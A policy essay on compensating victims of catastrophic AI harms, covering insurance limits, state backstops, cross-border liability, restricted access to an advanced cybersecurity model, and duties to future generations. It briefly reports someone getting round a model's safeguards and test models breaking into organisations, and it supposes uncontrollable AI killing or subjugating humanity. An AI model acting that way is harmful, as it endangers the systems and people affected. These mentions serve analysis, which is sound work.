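Sellers reports from the filing that Anthropic's insurance would not fully cover even the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss far short of a catastrophe. The company also disclosed that insurance covering its directors and officers against personal claims was becoming more expensive. Anthropic could afford the settlement, which is a little over 1% of the cash it now has.

OpenAI's position looked similar in 2025. Semafor, citing press reports, said the company had bought cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, an insurance broker. People familiar with the policy disagreed about its size, which may have been as much as $300 million. That would pay for the warehouse six times over, but it is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement and 0.03% of a trillion-dollar loss.

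OpenAI also considered setting investors' money aside for claims and creating a "captive", an insurance company it would own, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic plan to use investor funds to settle multibillion dollar lawsuits*. A captive can be a sensible way to organise savings, but it adds little for the victims of a catastrophe because the money in it is the developer's own. Insurers hold back because, according to Kevin Kalinich of Aon, they could cope with a large loss at one customer but not with a developer's mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". When so many customers claim at once, the premiums from unaffected customers can't cover the losses.

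Businesses that deploy AI may also be losing insurance cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. WR Berkley's wording would rule out claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers adopt, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If the freight company's policy has one, the warehouse may be suing a ten-lorry business that isn't insured for the accident.

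Excluding AI losses from ordinary policies may lead insurers to sell separate AI policies, as happened with cyberattacks. Until businesses buy those policies, victims bear more of the losses.

### What is left for the state

No American or European law determines who pays the missing $870 billion. The state would bear much of it by default, as hospitals treated the injured, people who could no longer work claimed benefits, and tax revenue fell. Governments might then choose to do more, as Congress did when it created a victims' fund within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The European product liability directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims when the responsible company is insolvent, preferably without public money. No state has yet guaranteed AI losses in advance, as some do to support nuclear insurance.

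Covering the whole $870 billion would cost American taxpayers about $2,500 for each of the country's 350 million people. Many of those people would be victims too, so they would be paying for part of their own compensation. Victims abroad would have to rely on their own governments, which might not pay as much.

Expecting a government bailout can make companies careless before any accident happens. Trout calls this carelessness "charity hazard". A developer that expects taxpayers to compensate the victims might also expect less anger from the public and its own investors, which would give it one less reason to buy the $100 million safeguard.

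### Could insurance make developers more careful?

Requiring developers to buy insurance they would not choose would add little compensation after the trillion-dollar accident, because no insurer is offering anything near $1 trillion. If a law required $50 billion of cover on top of the developer's $130 billion, the developer and its insurer would pay victims $180 billion, leaving others with 82% of the loss instead of 87%. The main argument for compulsory insurance therefore has to be that it would help prevent accidents.

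Trout argues that an insurer's efforts can prevent more harm than moral hazard causes, a result he calls a net regulatory effect. Insurers can inspect their customers and charge careless ones more, and they also have reason to fund safety research. American car insurers, for example, jointly pay for an institute that crash-tests vehicles, which their millions of customers could hardly have organised themselves. Trout expects the effect to be strongest for rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders. His employer insures AI but did not fund the article.

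He thinks the market will not produce such insurance by itself. He proposes a law that would require developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine losses, and forbid them to use captive insurers that they wholly own. One specialised insurer would cover the few large developers, who would ideally own it jointly.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff base their scepticism on cybersecurity, where for many years companies have faced lawsuits over stolen data and insurers have sold policies to cover them. Insurers were supposed to learn which defences worked and reward customers who used them, but they had trouble pricing attacks and often relied on security questionnaires that customers could easily answer well. An insurer that asked more of its customers could lose them to a less demanding competitor.

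Liability made some of this worse. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), an earlier study by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, found that insurers often sent hacked customers to a lawyer first. The lawyer then ran the technical investigation, and might tell the investigators not to write a report because people suing the customer could demand to see it. This protected the customer in court, but neither the insurer nor anyone else learned much from the attack. An AI developer facing a trillion-dollar claim would have even stronger reasons not to put its findings in writing.

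Trout's proposal addresses part of this. If a single insurer covers all the large developers, none of them can threaten to leave for a more relaxed one. Trout also prefers no-fault liability, where victims don't have to prove carelessness, because developers then gain less by hiding what went wrong. Hackers also adapt to defences in a way that a faulty model does not, although criminals who misuse a model do adapt.

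Measurement is harder to fix, because an insurer can reward only the care that it can see. Shavell's 1986 paper includes this condition, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that it also applies to compulsory insurance. An insurer can check that a developer has filters against weapons requests, and can run its own tests on the model. But it would have struggled to notice that the filters were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms, since Anthropic itself had missed this. On present evidence, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument on this point, though an insurer with a permanent team inside each developer might change that.

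The insurer's own stake may also be too small. With $50 billion of compulsory cover, halving the probability of the accident would save the insurer $25 million a year. Even if the insurer passed all of that on in a lower premium, the developer would gain $90 million in total from a safeguard that costs $100 million, and would still have no financial reason to buy it. The cover would have to exceed $70 billion to make the safeguard worth buying. A safeguard that also prevented smaller accidents would be worth buying at a lower level of cover, but a modest insurance requirement could easily have no effect on the developer's decision.

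Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that the developer pays for the catastrophic risk while it still has the money. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an accident like the one at the warehouse, with a cause that might have led to the trillion-dollar disaster. To make the developer pay the missing $870 million a year on average, a court would have to add $43.5 billion to the $50 million for the warehouse, which a company with $130 billion could pay.

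American courts could not currently do this. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, which would limit the addition to less than $500 million. Weil's scheme would need new law, and courts able to judge how close a small accident came to being a large one. Someone would also have to notice the small accident and trace it to a model. The first organisations that Anthropic's test models broke into had not done this.

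## What protection do people in other countries have?

Suppose the cold-storage warehouse is in Kenya, the freight company whose agent switched off the cooling is in Singapore, and the model's developer is in California. The owner has still lost $50 million of medicine, but now has to find a court that will hear the case, learn which country's law it will apply, and collect damages from a company that may have no office or bank account in Kenya.

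### Suing across borders

A court can hear a case only if it has jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the defendant. Courts usually have jurisdiction over companies based in their territory and often over foreigners who cause damage there. A Kenyan court might accept the warehouse's claim, though the developer could object that it never did business in Kenya. A Californian court clearly has jurisdiction over a Californian company, and British Columbia sued OpenAI there over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

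American courts can dismiss a case if another country would be a more convenient place to hear it. In 1984 a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, at a plant run by the Indian subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide. An American judge sent the victims' claims to India because most of the witnesses and records were there. India had claimed more than $3 billion, and settled in 1989 for $470 million. An American AI developer would find it harder to argue that the evidence is abroad, because its training records, safety tests and engineers are mostly in the United States.

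The court then has to choose which country's law to apply, traditionally that of the place where the harm happened. Tran lists this among the complications for cross-border claims, along with differences in what countries consider fair compensation. Suppose a model's error leaves two people unable to work for the last 25 years of their careers. One earned $60,000 a year in the United States and the other $3,000 a year in Kenya. If each court awards only lost earnings, the American gets $1.5 million and the Kenyan $75,000. A developer that cared only about money would spend up to twenty times as much to prevent the American's injury as the Kenyan's.

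If the warehouse wins in Kenya, it has to ask a California court to enforce the judgment, because the developer's money is in California. No general treaty requires American courts to do this, but most states, including California, will normally enforce a foreign money judgment if the foreign court was impartial and had jurisdiction. The developer could therefore argue a second time that the Kenyan court lacked jurisdiction.

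Even a very large judgment can be worthless. Ecuador's courts ordered the oil company Chevron to pay $9.5 billion for pollution in the Amazon, but Chevron had almost nothing in Ecuador to seize. In 2014 an American judge found that the plaintiffs' side had won through fraud and barred them from collecting in the United States, and their attempts in other countries also failed. The fraud makes this case unusual, but a plaintiff with an honest judgment would also have had to go abroad to collect.

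It may also be unclear whom to sue. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company whose medical chatbot, built on a free American model, gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient can probably sue the local company, but it may have little money, and it is unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly solves this problem for EU residents, but a Kenyan can't rely on it. The directive lets someone injured by a product from outside the EU claim against its importer or the manufacturer's representative inside the EU.

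In 2023, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. His case was much simpler than most of these victims' cases would be, because he knew which product had harmed him and who made it, and he lived in a rich country with good courts. He still never went ahead with the claim. A warehouse with $50 million at stake can afford lawyers on two continents, but a pharmacist who lost $5,000 of the medicine could win on every point and still lose money after legal fees.

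### Which losses find a payer

Some cross-border losses are much easier to compensate than others. Tran adopts the political scientist Louis Pauly's scheme, which sorts risks by complexity and by how long it takes to respond to them. Complexity here mostly means how hard it is to determine who was hurt, where, and by how much.

The spoiled medicine is a simple, short-term loss, which private insurance handles well, at least in countries with a developed insurance market. A nuclear accident is also fairly simple because everyone knows which reactor failed, but some of the illnesses appear decades later, and private insurers usually need state backing. A financial crash is complex and fast. Governments are tempted to protect themselves first, but they also have strong reasons to cooperate because they can immediately see the damage delay causes. Environmental decline is complex and slow, so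 each government can leave the problem to the others, and the victims are the least likely to be compensated.

Tran argues that AI doesn't fit into any one of these categories. The same model could spoil a warehouse of medicine, help someone attack a banking system, and gradually degrade the information that people rely on. A fund could cover some of these harms, as the COVAX programme did for vaccine injuries in poorer countries, but a fund designed for identifiable accidents would do little for slow, diffuse ones. The categories are conceptual, and nobody has measured how AI losses divide between them. They still help show where a victim might look for help, which for the most complex losses is usually a government.

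### When governments claim for their citizens

A government can take up its citizens' losses with the government of the country where the harm originated. The classic case is the Trail Smelter arbitration. Sulphur dioxide from a private company's smelter in British Columbia drifted into Washington State and damaged farms and forests there. The farmers had poor prospects in the courts of either country, so the two governments took over the dispute. Canada paid $350,000 for damage up to the start of 1932, and a tribunal awarded a further $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no country may let anyone use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another country, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It also limited the smelter's emissions.

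From this and later cases, international lawyers derive a general duty on states not to cause significant harm across borders, often called the no-harm rule. Canada paid even though the smelter was private, which makes the case a better precedent for AI than most. But a government with a claim over an American model would face several difficulties that the United States did not face in 1941.

One difficulty in applying the Trail Smelter rule to AI is proof. The smelter's fumes came from identifiable chimneys and blew down a valley, where scientists could measure them. If a criminal in a third country attacked a Kenyan bank with help from an American model, some older software and his own skill, it would be hard to show by clear and convincing evidence what the model contributed. The rule also grew out of physical pollution, and lawyers can dispute whether it covers a bank's frozen accounts.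 Jurisdiction is another difficulty. Canada had agreed to arbitrate, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Kenya would need American consent or a specific treaty to bring a case there.

The biggest obstacle may be that the duty only requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent harm. If the American government had required sensible safeguards and a disaster happened anyway, it could say that it had done its duty. Much of the residual risk would therefore stay with the victims' country, as it stays with the victims under a negligence rule.

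A treaty can remove the need to prove fault. Under a 1972 convention on damage by space objects, the state that launches an object is liable for the damage it does on the ground, however careful that state was. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

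In 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Farmers in several countries had to destroy food or keep animals off the market, and British restrictions on some sheep lasted until 2012. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the main nuclear liability conventions, and it paid other countries nothing. The affected countries' governments compensated many of the farmers with taxpayers' money.

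The treaty probably explains part of the difference, but C$3 million is also much easier to pay than the cost of Chernobyl, and no one had been hurt in Canada. Even joining a nuclear convention might not have been enough. As Tran explains, the western European and United Nations systems operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a member of one did not automatically create liability to victims in a member of the other.

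The space convention would be an attractive model for AI because it also covers private launches. If a private American rocket drops debris on a Kenyan farm, the United States owes the compensation, and Kenya doesn't need to sue the company in California. A similar treaty for AI would make the developer's home state pay for damage abroad, and that state could then recover the money from the developer. This would avoid the problems of jurisdiction and enforcement, but the states with the most developers would have the least reason to sign. Proof would also remain a problem, because a cyberattack often can't be traced to its source, while debris usually can.

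### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

People in other countries also depend on American decisions about who can use a model for defence. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because criminals could use it to exploit software flaws faster than anyone could repair them. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix the flaws first. The eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

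People abroad got some of the benefit immediately. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Once the maintainers had fixed it, a Kenyan hospital could install the fix as easily as an American one. But JPMorganChase could also use the model to look for flaws in its own private systems, which outsiders would not fix, and foreign banks wanted to do the same.

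Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said within a week that regulators had to understand the model's implications quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic then expected British banks to have it within days. At the end of May, the banks still didn't have access. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reports an interview in which Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share the model, but the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration".

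Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access to Mythos, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse (Reuters' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The bank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged the European Commission to press for access in Washington. In May, European regulators got a promise that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities that Bailey chairs (Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026)). Banks can learn from a briefing what kinds of attack to expect, but not where the vulnerabilities in their own software are.

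American institutions were not guaranteed access either. The Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest American banks to an emergency meeting about the model in April, but did not have access to it for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Some foreign institutions did get access. 杨, in *特朗普政府持续限制Anthropic最强模型Mythos，海外机构不可访问*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model early and that Japanese banks were included, while European banks were not. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been promised access after weeks of talks.

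On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with the most widely used systems is a sensible way to protect the most people, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even an attack that stopped every bank there would affect fewer than 100 million.

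Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners, for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times (2026), in *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*). Anthropic withdrew both models and said it believed the government had acted because someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Some early partners, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA lost its access (Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

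More than 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In mid-July, Anthropic said it had begun to give Mythos 5 to organisations abroad. *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* (Seers) quotes a government adviser who said very few banks in Britain had received access, mainly the British operations of American lenders. Large British banks still had no date for access.

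The June order also weakens one excuse the United States could offer under the no-harm rule. A government that can decide which foreigners may use a model will find it difficult to claim that it has no control over what its developers release. The order doesn't show that the United States broke its duty, since it was itself an attempt to prevent harm.

European law may not protect people from a model that isn't available in the EU. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act would apply if a developer blocked a model inside the EU but someone used it to break into European systems. Regulators' powers might depend on whether the model was on sale in the EU, even though people there could be exposed to it without being customers.

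### Delay has victims too

Nobody has shown that a foreign bank suffered an attack that earlier access would have prevented. In a July letter to a parliamentary committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that the new models had so far been used mostly to repair software, and that success in tests did not prove they could reliably attack well-defended targets. He also accepted that "some level of restricted access" was an important part of managing the risk. Every additional user adds to the risk of theft or misuse, and a stolen model could be used to attack hospitals in Kenya as well as in the United States.

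Restricting access to a model helps the people left out only if somebody uses the delay to protect them. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. A bank that got access in April 2026 had about 8 to 14 months to prepare. One that got access in October, when Anthropic introduced three levels of access for qualifying security teams, had 2 to 8 months. A hospital with no security team could not usefully apply. The head start may have been even shorter. Bailey noted in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made a similar leap.

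Software fixes can also endanger those who are slow to install them. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Poorer institutions often have old equipment and few technicians. Bailey warned that even without an attack, the volume of fixes could cause mistakes and outages, and this burden would be heaviest where staff are scarce.

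Poorer countries also lose a model's ordinary benefits while they wait. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, but a clinic abroad that used it to translate medical advice would have needed another tool during that time. A long delay for every advanced model would harm such a clinic far more, and richer countries could more easily buy alternatives or build their own. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools.

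This is a good argument against restricting access by nationality, but a weaker one for releasing a dangerous model to everyone. It would be safer to give essential services in more countries early access, along with money and technicians to make the repairs. Richer countries have a selfish reason to pay for this. In a letter to G20 finance ministers in August, Bailey pointed out that weak defences in one country could have consequences well beyond it, because "AI will not respect national borders" (Vasques (2026), in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*).

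### Paris and Manchester

The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November, acknowledges that the risks of frontier models are "inherently global" (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", mechanisms for shutting models down, and shared alerts about serious incidents. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that the text is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

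People outside the signatory countries could still gain from the declaration. Better testing by a developer makes a model safer in Kenya as well as in France. The alerts are less certain to help, because someone has to pass them on to a Kenyan hospital, which has to be able to act on them. A political declaration also gives nobody a right to early access, compensation or a court hearing. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so people everywhere remain exposed to models whose developers have promised none of this.

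Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a much better place than Paris to reach the main developers. Kenya has no seat of its own and would be represented only through the African Union. Most other countries are also represented only through a regional union, or not represented.

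G20 agreements are not legally binding and need every member's consent, so the United States could block or weaken anything its developers disliked. The outline contains no compensation scheme, but its disclosure rules could help the Kenyan warehouse in a Californian court, because a developer that had already reported similar incidents would find it hard to deny knowing about the danger.

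## What is owed to future people, who can neither agree nor sue?

The Kenyan warehouse owner can at least look for a court to hear a claim. Someone born in 2126 can't object to a model that a company releases this year, and if the model damages her world, the company may have closed decades before her birth.

In the worst case, the people who would have been born in 2126 never exist, because an engineered disease or an uncontrollable AI system has killed everybody. Humanity could also survive but permanently lose its freedom, to AI systems or to a small group of people who control them. Some past dictatorships fell partly because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and AI soldiers might never refuse. The gains from AI could last just as long. Nobody born since 1980 has had to fear smallpox, because earlier generations eradicated it. If a model helped researchers eradicate malaria, every later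 generation would benefit. People born in 2126 therefore have an interest in fast progress as well as in caution.

### What a loss in 2126 is worth today

Economists compare losses at different dates by discounting, which means shrinking a future loss by a fixed percentage for every year until it happens:

present value = loss / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years. At 3%, a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $52 billion today. At 1%, it is worth about $370 billion. A safeguard that costs $100 billion now and would certainly prevent the loss is therefore worth buying at 1% but not at 3%.

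There are good reasons to discount money. If someone invests $52 billion today and earns 3% a year above inflation, there will be $1 trillion for the victims in 2126 (provided that someone really does invest it). Future people will probably also be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. A standard formula separates this second reason from a more controversial one:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

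The growth rate of consumption is *g*, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The controversial term is *ρ*, the rate at which welfare itself counts for less because it comes later. If consumption grows by 1% a year and *γ* is 1, the discount rate is 1% when *ρ* is zero and 3% when *ρ* is 2%. The choice of *ρ* accounts for the whole difference between $370 billion and $52 billion.

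Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician behind this approach, called discounting welfare "ethically indefensible" in 1928. When someone is born seems as irrelevant to how much her pain matters as where she is born. Small discount rates also have extreme results over long periods. Discounting welfare at 3% a year, people in 1526 could have justified 2.6 million deaths today to prevent one in their own time.

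One argument for discounting welfare is that future people may never exist. The British government's 2006 Stern Review of climate change used a rate of 0.1% a year for this reason. At that rate, the welfare of people a century away counts for about a tenth less. This discount reflects only uncertainty about whether they will exist, so a person who does exist in 2126 would still matter as much as anyone else.

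Another argument for discounting is that a discount rate of zero would require too much sacrifice. If a sacrifice today brought a tiny benefit to every later generation, the benefits would add up without limit, and people now alive might have to live in near poverty to provide them. The philosopher Derek Parfit answered that we can limit what one generation must give up without pretending that later suffering matters less. His approach is better than discounting, because a fixed yearly percentage has nothing to do with how much anyone is sacrificing. But a government would still have to work out where the limit is, and an elected government can't simply ignore voters, who care more about their own children than about strangers in 2500.

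### 8,000 deaths or 10 billion

Häggström shows how much can depend on whether future people count. If releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people alive today is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If they count too, the expected loss is 10 billion lives.

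Bostrom's estimate assumes a billion people at a time for a billion years, each living for a century, which makes 10 million births a year. If welfare is discounted at 1% a year, all those births together count for about as much as 1 billion births today, so future people matter less in total than the people now alive. The expected loss among future people falls from 10 billion lives to 1,000.

Many people distrust such sums, partly because the probability is a guess. Nobody can test whether a release has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world, and the second figure would make the expected loss a thousand times smaller. The sums can also favor release. If the same model had a two-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction from another cause, such as a pandemic, releasing it would save 10 billion expected lives overall.

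A deeper worry is that a large enough number of future people can outweigh even a tiny probability. Bostrom has made much higher estimates for a future in which people settle other galaxies or live as computer simulations. Häggström points out that with some of these estimates, even a 1 in 10^30 chance of catastrophe would mean trillions of expected deaths, and he thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. The reasoning resembles Pascal's Wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. Häggström gives serious weight to the figure of 8,000 but won't call a release wrong on that basis alone.

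The larger figure also counts people who would never exist as if they had died. Someone who dies loses her future, but it is much less clear that someone who never exists loses anything.

### People who owe their existence to the mistake

Parfit found a related problem even where future people do exist. In his best-known case, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains why it is so hard to say whom this harms. The argument works equally well for an AI model whose release makes life a little better until about 2230 and leaves later generations much less free, though still with lives worth living:

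1. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child.
2. A widely used technology changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. By 2250, probably nobody alive would have existed without the release.
3. The release therefore hasn't made a woman born in 2250 worse off. Without it, she would never have existed.
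4. An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone.
5. So, if nobody else suffers, the release wasn't wrong.

Most people find the conclusion absurd, but courts have accepted similar reasoning. In "wrongful life" cases, a child with a serious genetic condition sues the doctors who failed to warn the parents. Most courts reject the claim because the parents would have had a different child if they had been warned. The woman born in 2250 would face the same objection if she sued.

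The argument doesn't excuse harm to people who would have existed anyway. The philosopher David Heyd imagines someone who buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Even if this changes which child he has, a neighbour's child can still be cut. A disease that escapes ten years after an AI model's release would injure billions of people who were already alive when the model was released. The argument applies to more of the victims as those people die and others replace them.

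David Boonin, another philosopher, accepts the conclusion. He thinks using up the resources seems wrong only because, in ordinary life, people with a low quality of life have usually been made worse off by someone. But most philosophers who have understood this distinction for forty years still think it is wrong to use them up.

Parfit himself rejected step 4. On an impersonal view, a world of free people in 2250 is better than a world of unfree people, whoever they are, and that is reason enough not to cause the worse one. The simplest version of this view adds up everyone's welfare, which implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes, if the total is higher. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Using average welfare instead avoids it, but implies that it is wrong to have a happy child whenever everyone else is happier.

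Other philosophers argue that an act can be bad for someone without leaving her worse off. An airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race wrongs him, even if the plane crashes and the refusal saves his life. Similarly, the woman born in 2250 might have a right not to be born into subjection. Parfit objected that someone who is glad to be alive might be taken to have waived such a right.

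This appeal to hypothetical consent is weaker than it looks. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery for $50,000. The child may well be glad to exist, but hardly anyone would conclude that it had agreed to be a slave. A developer that knowingly made money by leaving later generations less free would be acting similarly.

These replies differ on what is owed to whom. If future people have rights, the woman in 2250 has her own complaint, and it matters that nobody could ask for her consent. If the impersonal view is correct, the release may have been just as wrong, but she has no special claim against the developer, and her consent would not have been the issue.

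### Caution without future people

Much of the case for caution may not depend on any of this. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (He says he made up the risk figures.) People should go on using it until

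*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Dividing 10% by 1% gives 10, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, and they should stop when *v* reaches 10.

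How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, there is a limit to how good wealth can make a life, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, and the average American should never start using the AI.

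Population size and the discount rate cancel out of Jones's equation because everyone who shares in the gain also shares in the risk. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore gets the same answer as someone who cares about all future generations. This result depends on Jones's assumption that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

Jones adds that poor people should be more willing to gamble. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, so would accept even the 2% risk for a while. A release too dangerous for most Americans could therefore be attractive to many Kenyans, if they actually received the growth.

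His second model has a single, immediate risk, and AI may also lengthen lives. Using it is worthwhile if the risk is below

*δ** = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI)

where *U* is everyone's total discounted welfare. Growth is 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and *γ* is again 2. The highest acceptable risk is then 4.9%. Even unlimited consumption would raise this only to 7.1%, because of the ceiling. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at 10% growth jumps to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra money does.

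These figures don't depend on concern for future generations either, since they are the same if people ignore everyone not yet born and discount their own future at 1% a year. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for unlimited consumption alone, but rises from 30% to 91% if lives also become longer.

The 91% figure is high partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births each year, a similar calculation gives at most 50%. Either figure is a reason to be suspicious of adding up the welfare of distant generations. Jones acknowledges that the model also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, and future people could lose very little from a short delay.

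*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. Jones's condition is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income to spend and *δ* is the risk. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years of consumption for an American whose life is worth $10 million. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a 1% risk and an *η* of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 1.8% of its income.

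Jones's full model assumes that money could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under those assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best share was 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending barely reduced it. Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so the average deserves less trust than the general finding that large sums can be justified. Even 1% of American national income is about $300 billion a year.

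None of these results gives any weight to future generations. Counting just one future generation the size of the present population raises the 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think arguments from the far future would demand sacrifices too extreme for a democratic government to adopt as policy. Häggström now considers such arguments "an impractical detour" because AI may kill people who are alive today.

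He is probably right about extinction. But people now alive have little selfish reason to prevent a loss of freedom that begins after their deaths, or to pay for damage that appears in 2126. Someone else would have to speak for the people affected.

### Guardians and funds

A 2015 Welsh law created a Future Generations Commissioner, whose duties include acting as a guardian of future generations' interests. The commissioner advises 55 public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, and can review how they take account of the long term (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). These bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, but they may refuse for a good reason or do something else instead.

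Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, calls his power to carry out reviews "not a strong power", though it is the strongest he has. Commissioners have used it only twice, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Walker's funding comes from the ministers he is supposed to monitor. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 deliberately gives the public no enforceable rights, but the committee wants the government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges.

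Giving a representative of future people more power can lead politicians to abolish the post. Israel once had a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation, and politicians abolished the post after a single term. Future people can't vote to keep such a post, so it lasts only as long as today's politicians allow it.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has no authority over private AI developers but could press a health board to think harder about the AI systems it buys. A commissioner with power over developers would still have to guess whether people in 2126 would have wanted faster cures or more caution.

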